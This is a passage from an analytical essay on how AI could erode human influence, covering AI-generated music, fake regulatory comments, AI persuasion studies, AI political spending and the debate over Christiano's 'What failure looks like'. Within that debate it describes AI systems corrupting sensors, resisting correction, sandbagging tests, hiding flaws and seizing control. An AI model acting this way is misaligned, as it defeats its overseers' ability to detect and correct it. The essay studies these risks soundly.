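The Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, which Deezer commissioned, found little sign that people are simply adapting to AI music and growing more positive as they encounter more of it. Wendel reports that the share of Americans who consider AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points in a year, to 37 percent. Across all eight countries, more people had used AI than a year earlier, and more feared that it would reduce creativity in music. Brazilians were much more positive, with 61 percent calling it a valuable tool. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes data from the research company Luminate that also show declining interest in AI music, although about a third of people were indifferent.

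In the Ipsos survey, 80 percent wanted labels on all AI music, including music people make with AI assistance. Sixty percent wanted major charts to exclude fully AI-generated tracks. Leong's *AI‑Generated Music Surges to 44% of New Uploads on Deezer* puts that figure at 52 percent for the previous year. But only 41 percent of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated tracks, and 61 percent would listen to one out of curiosity. People seem to care more about knowing what they are hearing than about avoiding AI music.

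People's survey answers may also differ from what they play. A better test would offer the same songs to two groups and label them for only one. Deezer's listening figures can't replace this test, because the company labels AI albums and keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. The human judges who mostly rejected GPT-4's product descriptions provide somewhat better evidence of a preference for human work, because they chose between actual texts.

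Labeling also requires deciding how much AI use should call for a label. In the survey, 54 percent considered it unacceptable for a favorite artist to use AI to create a whole track with little human involvement, while 45 percent accepted using AI to produce, mix or master one. Deezer's detector is designed to identify fully AI-generated music, which leaves open how to label a song that a person wrote and sang over an AI backing track.

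Platforms have adopted very different rules. Deezer has labeled AI music since June 2025 and plans to let users exclude it from searches by the end of 2026. In July, it announced that it would remove AI tracks used for fraud or not streamed for six months. It withholds royalties for plays it identifies as fraudulent, but has not announced a general ban on paying for AI music. Bandcamp has banned AI music entirely, according to We Rave You (2026), which also reports that Spotify removed 75 million AI-generated tracks. The law firm Venable (2026), apparently referring to the same removal, describes the tracks as spam, so the number may include music made by people. Spotify, Tidal and YouTube Music were still accepting fully AI-generated uploads in the spring of 2026.

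The shared royalty pool gives platforms only a weak reason to look for fake plays. In the earlier example, the service pays out $1 million with or without the bots, and musicians bear the whole loss. The service suffers only if musicians or subscribers leave in protest. The service could instead divide each subscriber's fee among the musicians that subscriber plays. A fake account could then never earn more than its subscription fee, so a scheme like Smith's would lose money unless somebody else was paying for the accounts.

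## Votes, tax revenue and political influence

Bots can pose as voters as easily as they pose as music listeners, which can mislead officials who use letters, public comments, polls and donations to learn what people want. Officials also need a reason to care what people want. Elections give them one, and so does the state's need for taxpayers, civil servants and soldiers. Officials may still have such a reason when most of the letters they receive are fake, and may lack one even when their polling is perfect.

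### Fake comments

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them more for faster service, and received more than 22 million. Nearly 18 million were fake, according to an investigation by the New York Attorney General's office that Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. GovTech's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes about 8.5 million of the fake comments to a campaign funded by the broadband industry, which wanted the repeal, and 7.7 million to a 19-year-old college student, who opposed it. CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021) adds that Congress received half a million fake letters.

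The broadband industry had hired marketing firms to find supporters. It was paying for a count, like the officials in Hanoi who paid for rat tails, and some of the firms invented supporters. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and that three of the marketing firms paid $4.4 million in penalties and forfeited profits.

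Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner discuss the case in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. The manipulation was easy to spot because only 6 percent of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total. Ignoring every duplicate would still have been a mistake. About 4 million comments were real but only about 1.3 million were unique, so at least 2.7 million real comments must have shared their text with another comment. Many were presumably form letters from people who meant what they signed.

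Kreps and Kriner write that the government foiled the manipulation, but detecting it had little effect. The commission repealed the rules in 2017 even though signs of fraud were already visible, and the Attorney General's report came out in 2021. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, also argue that investigators caught the fraud because it was crude, and that AI can now produce large numbers of comments that seem genuine.

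*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that the alarm about fake comments is excessive and rests on a misunderstanding of the comment process. Agencies are supposed to weigh evidence and arguments, not count supporters, and a false name doesn't make a good argument worse. This is a fair point about technical rules, but it applies less to legislators, who want to know how many of their constituents care about an issue. An agency could also struggle if AI sent it a hundred thousand different arguments, each with invented evidence that its staff had to check.

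### Letters to legislators

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would treat AI-written letters as real. Student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers gave these letters to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as examples for generating more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

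The response rates differed by only 2 percent overall. They were almost identical on gun control and health care, but about 4 percent lower for the AI letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. The AI letters did slightly better on education, possibly by chance. Some of the AI letters contained obvious mistakes. One introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious.

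A reply shows that an office thought a letter worth answering, but it doesn't show that the letter changed anyone's vote. The students' letters were also part of the experiment, so all the replies were to invented constituents. Lobbyists could always have hired people to write such letters, and AI mainly makes them cheaper. If a student takes half an hour per letter and earns $15 an hour, 32,398 letters cost about $243,000. If AI writes them at one cent each, they cost $324.

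Real letters also become less informative when AI makes them easier to write. Kreps and Kriner point out that the effort of writing used to show how much the writer cared. A constituent who asks an AI assistant to write to her senator still reveals which side she is on, but no longer shows that she cared enough to spend an evening writing.

Software that detects AI text only partly helps. Kreps and Kriner cite accuracy rates close to 90 percent. Suppose an office receives 10,000 letters, of which AI wrote 1,000, and its software classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly. The software will flag 900 AI letters and 900 human ones, so half of the flagged letters will be human-written. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on district polls and town meetings. A random poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points no matter how many letters arrive, as long as the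 pollster knows the respondents are real.

### Persuading real voters

An accurate poll can mislead officials if somebody has just changed people's minds and the change won't last. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

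The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI raised it by another 4.6 points. Forty-three debaters then practiced against the AI and studied what it would have said in their earlier conversations, but the AI still raised agreement by 4.1 points more than they did. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters.

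The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship to whether listeners thought they had been lied to. Christiano's distinction between persuading someone and helping them find out what is true therefore matters in practice, because a campaign that picks its AI system by how many minds it changes has little reason to pick an accurate one.

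In another experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with 18 professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A poll taken the day after an AI campaign, or the amount of money the campaign raised, could greatly overstate lasting support. A referendum held that day would be worse, because it could pass a law that outlasts the opinions behind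 it.

Real voters are harder to reach than the participants, who were paid to take part, and few will spend 14 minutes debating policy with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. But if every side uses the same few AI systems, the companies that build them gain influence by deciding which positions the systems will argue for.

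### Governments that don't need taxpayers

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, motivated soldiers and people who would pay taxes without constant coercion. Governments still depend heavily on taxing work. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes supplied about half of US federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, but taxes on work probably still supply well over half of the total.

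Suppose a government collects 70 units of revenue from taxes on work and 30 from other sources. If every worker stopped paying, it would lose 70 percent of its revenue. If it also collected 600 from AI companies, it would lose only 10 percent. Workers would be paying as much as before, but the government would have much less reason to fear that they might stop.

Some governments already live on income that doesn't come from their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues say that people who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that such a government can use its wealth to keep elites and the army loyal. Drago and Laine (2025) base their whole argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on this comparison. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to do worse than more diverse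 economies at raising ordinary people's living standards. Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will gain little by investing in people, so they will have similar incentives, with much higher stakes.

Researchers disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries might have been undemocratic for other reasons. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, some since the nineteenth century, and found that growing oil income did not generally make a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that oil had hindered democracy only since about 1980, after many governments had taken control of profits that used to go to foreign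 companies.

If Ross and Andersen are right, the political effect of money depends on who receives it. Taxes on AI income would then be politically risky. They would help people keep their share of wealth, but they would also make the government less dependent on its citizens. But the evidence that oil helps existing dictatorships survive is stronger than the evidence that it destroys established democracies.

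Norway was a democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is. It saves most of its oil revenue in a public fund, aims to spend only the fund's expected return of about 3 percent a year, and continues to tax its citizens heavily. A country could treat AI revenue the same way, but the amount it could spend under this rule would rise as the fund grew. Suppose the government in the earlier example saved all 600 of its AI revenue each year. After 20 years, even without any returns, it would have 12,000 and could spend 360 a year, far more than the 70 it gets from workers.

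A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that good institutions prevent the curse. In an economic model that Princeton University describes, institutions play a role but don't guarantee that a region avoids the curse. Regions with more human and social capital before extraction begins are much more likely to end up with a diverse economy and strong institutions. But a shock such as a fall in commodity prices can still push a diverse region into a dependence on its resource that may be hard to escape.

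Oil revenue helps fund Norway's government, but the country still needs teachers, tax inspectors and soldiers. Its experience therefore suggests only that a democracy can survive a large income from outside its tax base. No oil state has tested what happens when a government could also replace its staff with AI. Unlike oil fields, AI companies can also move abroad. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies might depend less on its voters but more on those companies.

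### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors already try to turn money into political influence. In the 2026 US midterm elections, they funded two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its funders include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has funding from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million.

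At least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. This doesn't show that Leading the Future's money was more effective, because many of its candidates had safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and 8 who each have an even chance should expect 42 winners even if its money has no effect. White (2026) argues in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI groups deliberately give modest sums to near-certain winners, partly to buy loyalty and partly to improve their record. A win rate is a proxy for influence, and a group can raise it just by choosing easier races.

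By the morning after the election, White counted twelve competitive races as called, and the side that crypto and AI groups favored had lost nine of them. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money was the crypto industry's spending against Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. On White's figures, AI groups spent only about $7 million in the nine lost races, some of it during primaries. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that just 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The November results are therefore a weak test of how much AI money can influence elections.

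The two networks had already had their biggest contest in June, in a New York Democratic primary, where they spent $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, the main sponsor of the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit, whose rounded figures add up to slightly more than the total. Bores had more AI money behind him than against him, but lost to Micah Lasher by about 35 percent to 39. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* points out that Lasher had always been the favorite. He had the support of the district's longtime congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg. The attacks may even have made Bores better known. In his victory speech, Lasher said he wouldn't take his cues from either of the AI companies involved.

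*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that a group closely linked to Leading the Future backed Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, with $4.8 million in the final weeks of the campaign. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, so association with the industry may have hurt her. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and a national swing that large would have defeated some Republicans whatever their views on AI.

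Money can also influence legislators without changing who wins. A legislator who saw $8 million spent on defeating Bores might decide not to propose an AI law of her own. Donors who want to stop a bill also need fewer allies than those who want to pass one, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. But candidates don't always side with the donors who backed them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, and he came out in favor of state AI rules that its funders oppose. What the new Congress does about AI will be better evidence of the donors' influence than the election results.

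After the Bores race, Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million because OpenAI employees strongly objected. Employees would lose that leverage if AI systems could do their jobs.

### When voters choose but machines govern

The midterms frustrated some very rich donors because votes still decided who took office. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue but have less effect on what governments do. Politicians might rely on AI systems to recommend, write, interpret and enforce laws. This could reduce crime and petty corruption and improve public services.

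Suppose voters elect a government that promises to reduce evictions. An AI system advises ministers on what is feasible and drafts the bill, and other systems decide which tenants qualify and enforce the rules. If advice, drafting, interpretation and enforcement each preserve 80 percent of what voters wanted, about 41 percent remains after all four. If each preserves 99 percent, about 96 percent remains. Voters can replace the ministers at the next election, but the new ones will probably use the same systems.

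Human officials also distort policy. They delay things they dislike, protect their own departments and sometimes take bribes, so a reliable AI system might carry out voters' wishes more faithfully than they do. However, it would be hard to check whether it had. A minister can question an official and compare the answers with what colleagues say, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI decisions could be too complex for people to review without the help of more AI.

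Verified identity would make it easier to trust public comments. If the agency had required commenters to prove that they were real adults who hadn't already commented on the rule, the marketing firms and the student could not have submitted millions of fakes. The agency wouldn't need to know anyone's name if a separate body issued the proof. But the requirement could exclude people who lack documents or fear being traced. It also wouldn't stop real people from repeating what a persuasive chatbot told them, or give a government any reason to listen to the comments it receives.

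Citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen by lot study an issue and recommend a policy, deal better with persuasion. No lobby can add members, and the members have time to hear both sides and get claims checked, unlike the participants in the persuasion experiments. A random group of 100 has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is better for judging arguments than for measuring opinion. Its members might also rely on AI for their research, and a government that doesn't need the public can ignore their advice unless the law requires a vote on it.

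Keeping human officials who can refuse orders helps keep a government dependent on people. Suppose a government needs 10,000 police officers to arrest its peaceful opponents. It probably can't find that many willing officers. If machines do most of the work and it needs only 500, it can choose the most loyal. A law could require a human officer to approve each arrest and protect officers who refuse, but it would help little if the government could choose which officers approve arrests.

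Officials can also refuse orders they ought to follow, as many in the American South did when federal courts told them to desegregate schools. It would be safer to let a refusal suspend an order until it is reviewed by an independent court with human judges whom the government can't replace at will.

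## Whether people could notice and correct the gap

Courts, taxes and citizens' assemblies can help only if people notice a problem while they can still act. With most bad measures so far, somebody could eventually compare the number with what it described. For example, a Soviet builder who opened a crate of enormous nails could see that the quota had led the factory to make the wrong nails. This comparison gets harder when AI systems produce the number, explain it and propose the fixes.

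### Why the warning might not come

Christiano expects repairs to become too complex for people. He also argues in *What failure looks like* that AI systems would optimize for looking prosperous, because that is easy to measure. A country that stopped to examine the problem would fall behind economically and militarily while its neighbors' figures kept improving. People really would be getting richer for a while, and he doesn't expect any single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people would vaguely sense a problem and demand reform without knowing what to reform.

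Suppose a police department wants fewer burglary reports in a city with 1,000 burglaries a year, 800 of which are reported. Good policing might cut burglaries to 700 and reports to 560. If the department instead made reporting so unpleasant that only half of victims did it, burglaries could rise to 1,100 and reports would still fall to 550, making the department look slightly better than if it had policed well.

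Something similar happened with CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and decide promotions. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) takes the details from a podcast, so the figures are rough. At one point, New York's reported crime was down 80 percent, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. If the records were initially complete, there were now three crimes for every one recorded. People found out about the gap because officers knew what they had left out and were willing to talk.

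Clarke worries that AI systems would be harder to catch because people can't easily interpret them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that people can inspect a neural network more easily than a brain, so replacing officials one by one wouldn't necessarily make an institution harder to understand. Another commenter answered that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, since the editor can answer questions. Shah and Clarke agreed that competition might favor institutions designed around AI from the start, and that these could be much harder to interpret than today's.

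Tampering could also begin earlier, with the sensors people use to observe the world. Carl Shulman, commenting on *What failure looks like*, quoted Christiano's earlier warning that an AI system judged by what its sensors show could corrupt them. Christiano replied that most ways of doing this leave hints along the way, which a weaker AI system could recognize and penalize. He expects this defense to fail eventually, but late. He also points out that preventing small failures can remove the warnings that would prepare people for a large one.

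### What could make the loss permanent

People may believe a warning and still not act on it. Clarke lists five factors that could stop them from correcting the problem. Companies and governments that give up a useful AI system fall behind rivals that keep it. People who profit from the system lobby against limits. Others sincerely disagree about whether it does harm, partly because its defenders can cite rising figures and its critics have only a feeling that life could be better. Society comes to depend on the system, and people stop learning the skills they would need to replace it. The AI systems may also resist being changed, because that would lower their scores.

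Clarke expects competition, lobbying and disagreement to delay a correction, and dependence and resistance to make the loss permanent. Shah also thought dependence and resistance mattered most. Clarke compares dependence on AI to dependence on electricity. If researchers showed that using electricity would make the distant future somewhat worse, people would try to modify the grid and look for errors in the research, but they would be very unlikely to switch it off. Ben Pace's summary of the debate, *Distilling the Discussion* (2020), compares giving up AI to living like the Amish, only more extreme. Most people never consider living that way. However, the Amish show that a community can refuse some technology if its neighbors leave it in peace.

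Clarke's historical examples support some of the factors better than others. Competition, lobbying and disagreement all slowed action on climate change. Five oil companies had spent €251 million since 2010 on lobbying to weaken European climate law. But climate damage is hard to reverse for physical reasons, which don't apply to a badly designed measure of profit.

The adoption of farming is a better example of dependence. Farming may have made people less healthy for thousands of years, although researchers disagree about what the skeletons show. It could support larger populations, so farmers displaced the foragers around them. After some generations, farmers could not have returned to foraging even if nobody had opposed it, because they had too many people to feed that way and had probably lost the skills.

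The colonization of New Zealand is the closest historical parallel to the whole process. The Māori were the only people there in 1769, and trade with the British at first made them better off. Each tribe needed guns because tribes without them suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848, the British bought more than 30 percent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once the British were established, they began breaking agreements, confiscating land and waging war. By 1872, they had a great deal of control over the country's future.

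Shah found the Māori's loss of control to British settlers a surprisingly good analogy for AI takeover. But in that case one group of people took control from another, and the settlers had their own interests from the day they landed. The Māori couldn't inspect or redesign what the British wanted, while people can at least try to do both with AI systems.

Clarke chose cases where correction failed or came late, and suggests looking for others where it worked in time. One is the 1987 ozone treaty, in which governments agreed to phase out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, even though companies profited from them and no country could solve the problem alone. Scientists could measure the damage directly, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. Neither condition would necessarily hold in an economy run by AI.

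Resistance by AI systems is the most contested factor. Clarke thinks it depends on how general the systems are. A police AI that has to minimize complaints by the end of each day might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it wouldn't spend years persuading the public that complaining is useless. A more general system might cut funding for research into better goals or turn its critics against one another.

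The debate continued under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), where the objection was that an AI system that deliberately plans to overcome human opposition is a misaligned agent of the kind people fear in a sudden takeover, not just a system optimizing an easy measure. Christiano replied that he had never meant to make that distinction. He doesn't know whether advanced AI systems will pursue the measures used in training or other goals learned during it, and he doesn't think it matters much. A reader who considers such agents unlikely can drop this factor from Clarke's list. The other four still make a strong argument for long delays and a weaker one for permanence.

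Permanent loss could also be tolerable. Clarke considers outcomes ranging from slow extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people kept correcting the proxies until the proxies captured most of what matters. Christiano seems to have had an outcome between these in mind, with human values surviving as one influence among many. Clarke doesn't see why that should be the most likely result.

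### Repairs that shift the burden

People usually use one institution to correct another. Governments regulate markets, voters replace governments, and journalists and churches shame companies and governments alike. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can just as easily harm each other through these connections. Tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence both the law and public attitudes. A company that no longer needed people could do the same with more money and better tools.

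A sincere attempt to close the gap can also leave people more vulnerable to the state. If machines take most jobs, the obvious answer is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Suppose a woman earns 40 in wages and receives 10 from the state. If the state wanted to punish her for joining a protest, it could take away a fifth of her income. If her wages fall to 5 and the state pays her 45, her total income is unchanged, but the state can now take away nine tenths of it. She has also lost her economic influence over the state.

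Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and they give another example. A state that protects people from manipulative AI culture has to decide what counts as manipulation, so it gains power over what people read and say. Giving voters more direct control of the state would limit that power, but it would also make the state more likely to do whatever that culture had persuaded voters to want.

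A repair does more harm than good only if the institution taking on the burden is itself drifting away from people and can use its new leverage. Dependence alone is not enough, since every safeguard depends on something else, and people still prefer a state that pays pensions to one that doesn't. A law could make the income hard to withhold, for instance by placing the money in a fund that pays every adult automatically and that ministers can't touch. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that courts have to enforce that law, and that the same pressures act on courts. They are right if all institutions drift at about the same time. If courts change much more slowly than the labor market, moving the burden to them could delay the problem by decades.

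### Why people might correct it after all

In *Critiquing “What failure looks like”* (2019), the pseudonymous writer Grue_Slinky offered three objections to Christiano's argument but didn't claim that any was decisive. One concerns historical precedent. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, so he removed vinegar from the list of foods. The next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and followed a common-sense diet.

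Dantzig had a powerful new optimizer and a bad proxy, but nothing terrible happened, and he and his colleagues went on to use the method successfully on many other problems. The story shows that people readily correct a proxy when its failure is absurd, visible in advance and easy to reject. Dantzig could tell something was wrong without drinking the vinegar, and no rival could gain an advantage over him by drinking it. A better test of Christiano's argument would have been a diet that tasted good but damaged his kidneys after twenty years.

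Shulman replies that he expects people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it at once to build better-aligned AI and to undo most of the damage from systems such as those that maximize clicks on Facebook. If they have lost the power to undo it, he argues, they will go on to lose nearly all control. He concludes that "the intermediate scenarios are unstable". This challenges Christiano's account of a slow decline, because people would either recover or lose nearly all control.

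A small model shows when he would be right. Suppose 10 faulty measures come into use each year, and people with good AI advisers can repair 15. But the faulty measures in use also mislead the advisers, so every 10 of them reduce the number of repairs by one a year. With 50 in use, people repair 10 and the number stays the same. With 40, they repair 11, and the backlog shrinks faster each year until it is gone. With 60, they repair only 9, and the backlog grows until they can't repair anything. Society can stay between these two outcomes only at exactly 50, and any small change moves it toward one of them.

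Damage might also make repairs easier, because visible harm attracts attention and money. If people could repair 5 faulty measures a year plus one for every 10 in use, the number of faulty measures would settle at 50, whether it started above or below that. Tax avoidance seems to work this way. Governments close the loopholes that cost them the most and accountants find new ones, so avoidance continues but stays limited. A society could go on like this with AI for a long time. The halfway state is therefore unstable only if damage weakens people's ability to repair it, as it would if the faulty systems also supplied the advice.

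Shulman's optimistic scenario also assumes that the people in charge want to fix the problem. Facebook's managers could tell without more advanced AI that viral misinformation had caused problems in the 2016 election. According to Clarke, the company still spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019, when regulators were trying to act. Better advice helps much less when the person receiving it profits from the problem than when they are making an honest mistake.

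People would also have to be able to check the repairs. Another commenter objected that fairly aligned AI systems, when asked to solve alignment, might aim at the wrong thing. The plan works if people can check the answers, but if they can easily do that, supervising AI was never very difficult. The objection overstates the problem a little, since people often recognize a good solution that they couldn't have found. A patient can tell that a treatment has stopped her pain without knowing any chemistry, but she can't tell whether it has raised her risk of cancer.

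Christiano has to assume that the faults stay hidden or the repairs stay blocked for long enough. He thinks people will probably align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe, but that if they fail, a slow decline is the most likely form of failure. He also accepts that the decline might be short, with about a year between things going seriously wrong and AI systems openly seizing control. In that time, people would see an annual official statistic about once.

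Shulman suggested an outcome between the extremes. AI systems might take over some countries, such as the United States and China, while humans kept control of Japan's AI systems and both kinds of state survived. People in Japan would still control their own affairs but have little say over most of the world.

Kulveit and colleagues agree with part of Shulman's case. They propose, among other things, AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition that is displacing people. If such delegates existed and most people could afford one, many of Clarke's obstacles would be smaller. Delegates could negotiate agreements that rivals now fail to reach, and explain to a busy voter why a reassuring figure was wrong. But nobody yet knows how to verify that a delegate is faithful, and a flawed one would be well placed to hide its flaws.

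### Indicators of human control

People could act earlier if they could measure their loss of control directly. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics, but they admit that there is often no outside reference point for judging how well a society serves people. The table lists their main suggestions, with an example of how someone could game each one.

| Indicator | How someone could game it |
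|---|---|
| Labor share of GDP | Owners pay themselves salaries instead of dividends |
| AI share of GDP, counted separately from labor and capital | A company credits the AI's work to a few nominal employees |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | A manager approves each decision without reading it |
| Amount that AI systems spend unsupervised | One person "supervises" a million purchases |
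| Share of popular content made mainly by people | A person changes a sentence and signs the work |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | A company calls its companion product an assistant |
| AI systems' ability to persuade people and move them emotionally | A model recognizes the test and holds back |
| Complexity of legislation | A one-page law leaves all the details to an AI-run agency |
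| Role of AI in courts, policymaking and security | A human official signs whatever the system drafts |
| Effect of elections and other democratic mechanisms on outcomes | A government holds votes only on questions where it will accept either answer |

A company can use a human signature to make a machine's decision look like a person's. Suppose a manager approves 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than 29 seconds for each, even without a break. Counting her approvals would make human control look complete. A better test would be to secretly insert 100 decisions that independent experts know to be bad and count how many she rejects. If she rejects only 4, her approval means very little. Somebody outside the company would have to choose the test decisions, because the company could make them easy to spot.

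The effect of elections is the most important item in the table and the hardest to measure. Suppose voters and the government's AI advisers agree on 90 of 100 issues, and the government always follows the advisers. Policy matches public opinion on 90 issues, which looks like a healthy democracy, but voters have no influence. Researchers could detect this only by looking at the other 10 issues. If the advisers become persuasive enough to change voters' minds on those 10, policy will match opinion on every issue, and researchers would need a record of what people thought before the persuasion began.

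Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how a change in one area affects the others, for instance by measuring how much AI systems take part in lobbying and financial regulation. They consider it an open question how to distinguish AI that strengthens people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. A doctor who overrules her diagnostic software once a month may be deferring to it blindly, or the software may be right nearly every time. How often she objects doesn't show which is true, but it would help to know whether she catches the software's mistakes and what happens when she objects.

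### Putting the indicators together

A disempowerment index would combine such indicators into one number, which would be easier to publish and follow than ten separate series. Its designers would have to decide how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a country scores 90 out of 100 for the economy, 90 for culture and 30 for politics. Its average is 70, the same as a country that scores 70 on all three. If control of the state protects everything else, the first country is in much more danger. An index that reported only the lowest score would show 30 for the first country, but it would miss any changes in the economy and culture that left both scores above 30.

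Once governments cared about the index, they would try to raise it in the easiest way they could. For example, they might pay people to write songs nobody listens to rather than give up an automated police force. Publishing the index's components would make this easier to spot. An independent office could also change some of its tests without notice, though this would make it harder to compare one year with the next. The office would need protection from the government it was measuring, since a state that gained from a passive population would have an incentive to choose indicators that made it look good.

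In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN member states asked for an expert group to recommend a small number of indicators to complement GDP. A 2023 UN framework had listed well-being and agency among the outcomes worth measuring, and participatory governance among the things that support them. These measures would reveal some harms that GDP misses, such as worse health during an AI investment boom.

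They would be less useful for detecting a loss of control. A population that was well cared for but had no influence could score very highly on health, income, education and life satisfaction. Agency and participation are more relevant, but statisticians usually measure them with surveys and counts such as voter turnout. An AI system that made people feel consulted would raise the survey score, and compulsory voting would raise turnout. Comparing people's sense of influence with separate tests of their actual influence would be more informative than either alone, because a growing gap between the two would be a warning.

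### Empowerment as a formal measure

A more abstract measure asks how much difference a person's choices can make. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 under the name "empowerment". It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world. If A is the action and S is the later state, then

empowerment = max I(A; S),

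where I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, or how much someone who sees the state learns on average about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the person could distribute her choices among the available actions. It therefore depends on what she could do, and a person who never uses her options keeps them in the calculation.

Suppose a woman can press one of eight buttons, and each reliably sends her by train to a different town. If she presses them equally often, someone who sees where she ends up can tell which button she pressed. Identifying one of eight equally likely buttons takes three yes-or-no questions, so her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Now an AI system takes over the trains and sends her to the first town if she presses any of the first four buttons, and to the second town otherwise. Her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and each lost bit halves the number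 of outcomes she can bring about. A count of her formal choices would show no change, because she still has eight buttons.

Unreliable obedience also reduces her empowerment a lot. Suppose the system obeys her half the time and otherwise picks one of the eight towns at random. She can still reach all eight, and she gets her choice about 56 percent of the time because the random pick sometimes matches it. But her empowerment is only about 0.78 bits, less than the 1 bit she would have with a reliable choice between two towns.

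The measure would also detect the misled investor's problem, but only if somebody tests the water. If the river stays dirty whether or not she pays for a cleanup, her spending carries zero bits of information about the river, however much money she has. But her advisers send her a photograph of a clean river when she pays and of a dirty one when she doesn't, so a measurement based on the photographs would show that she has a full bit of control.

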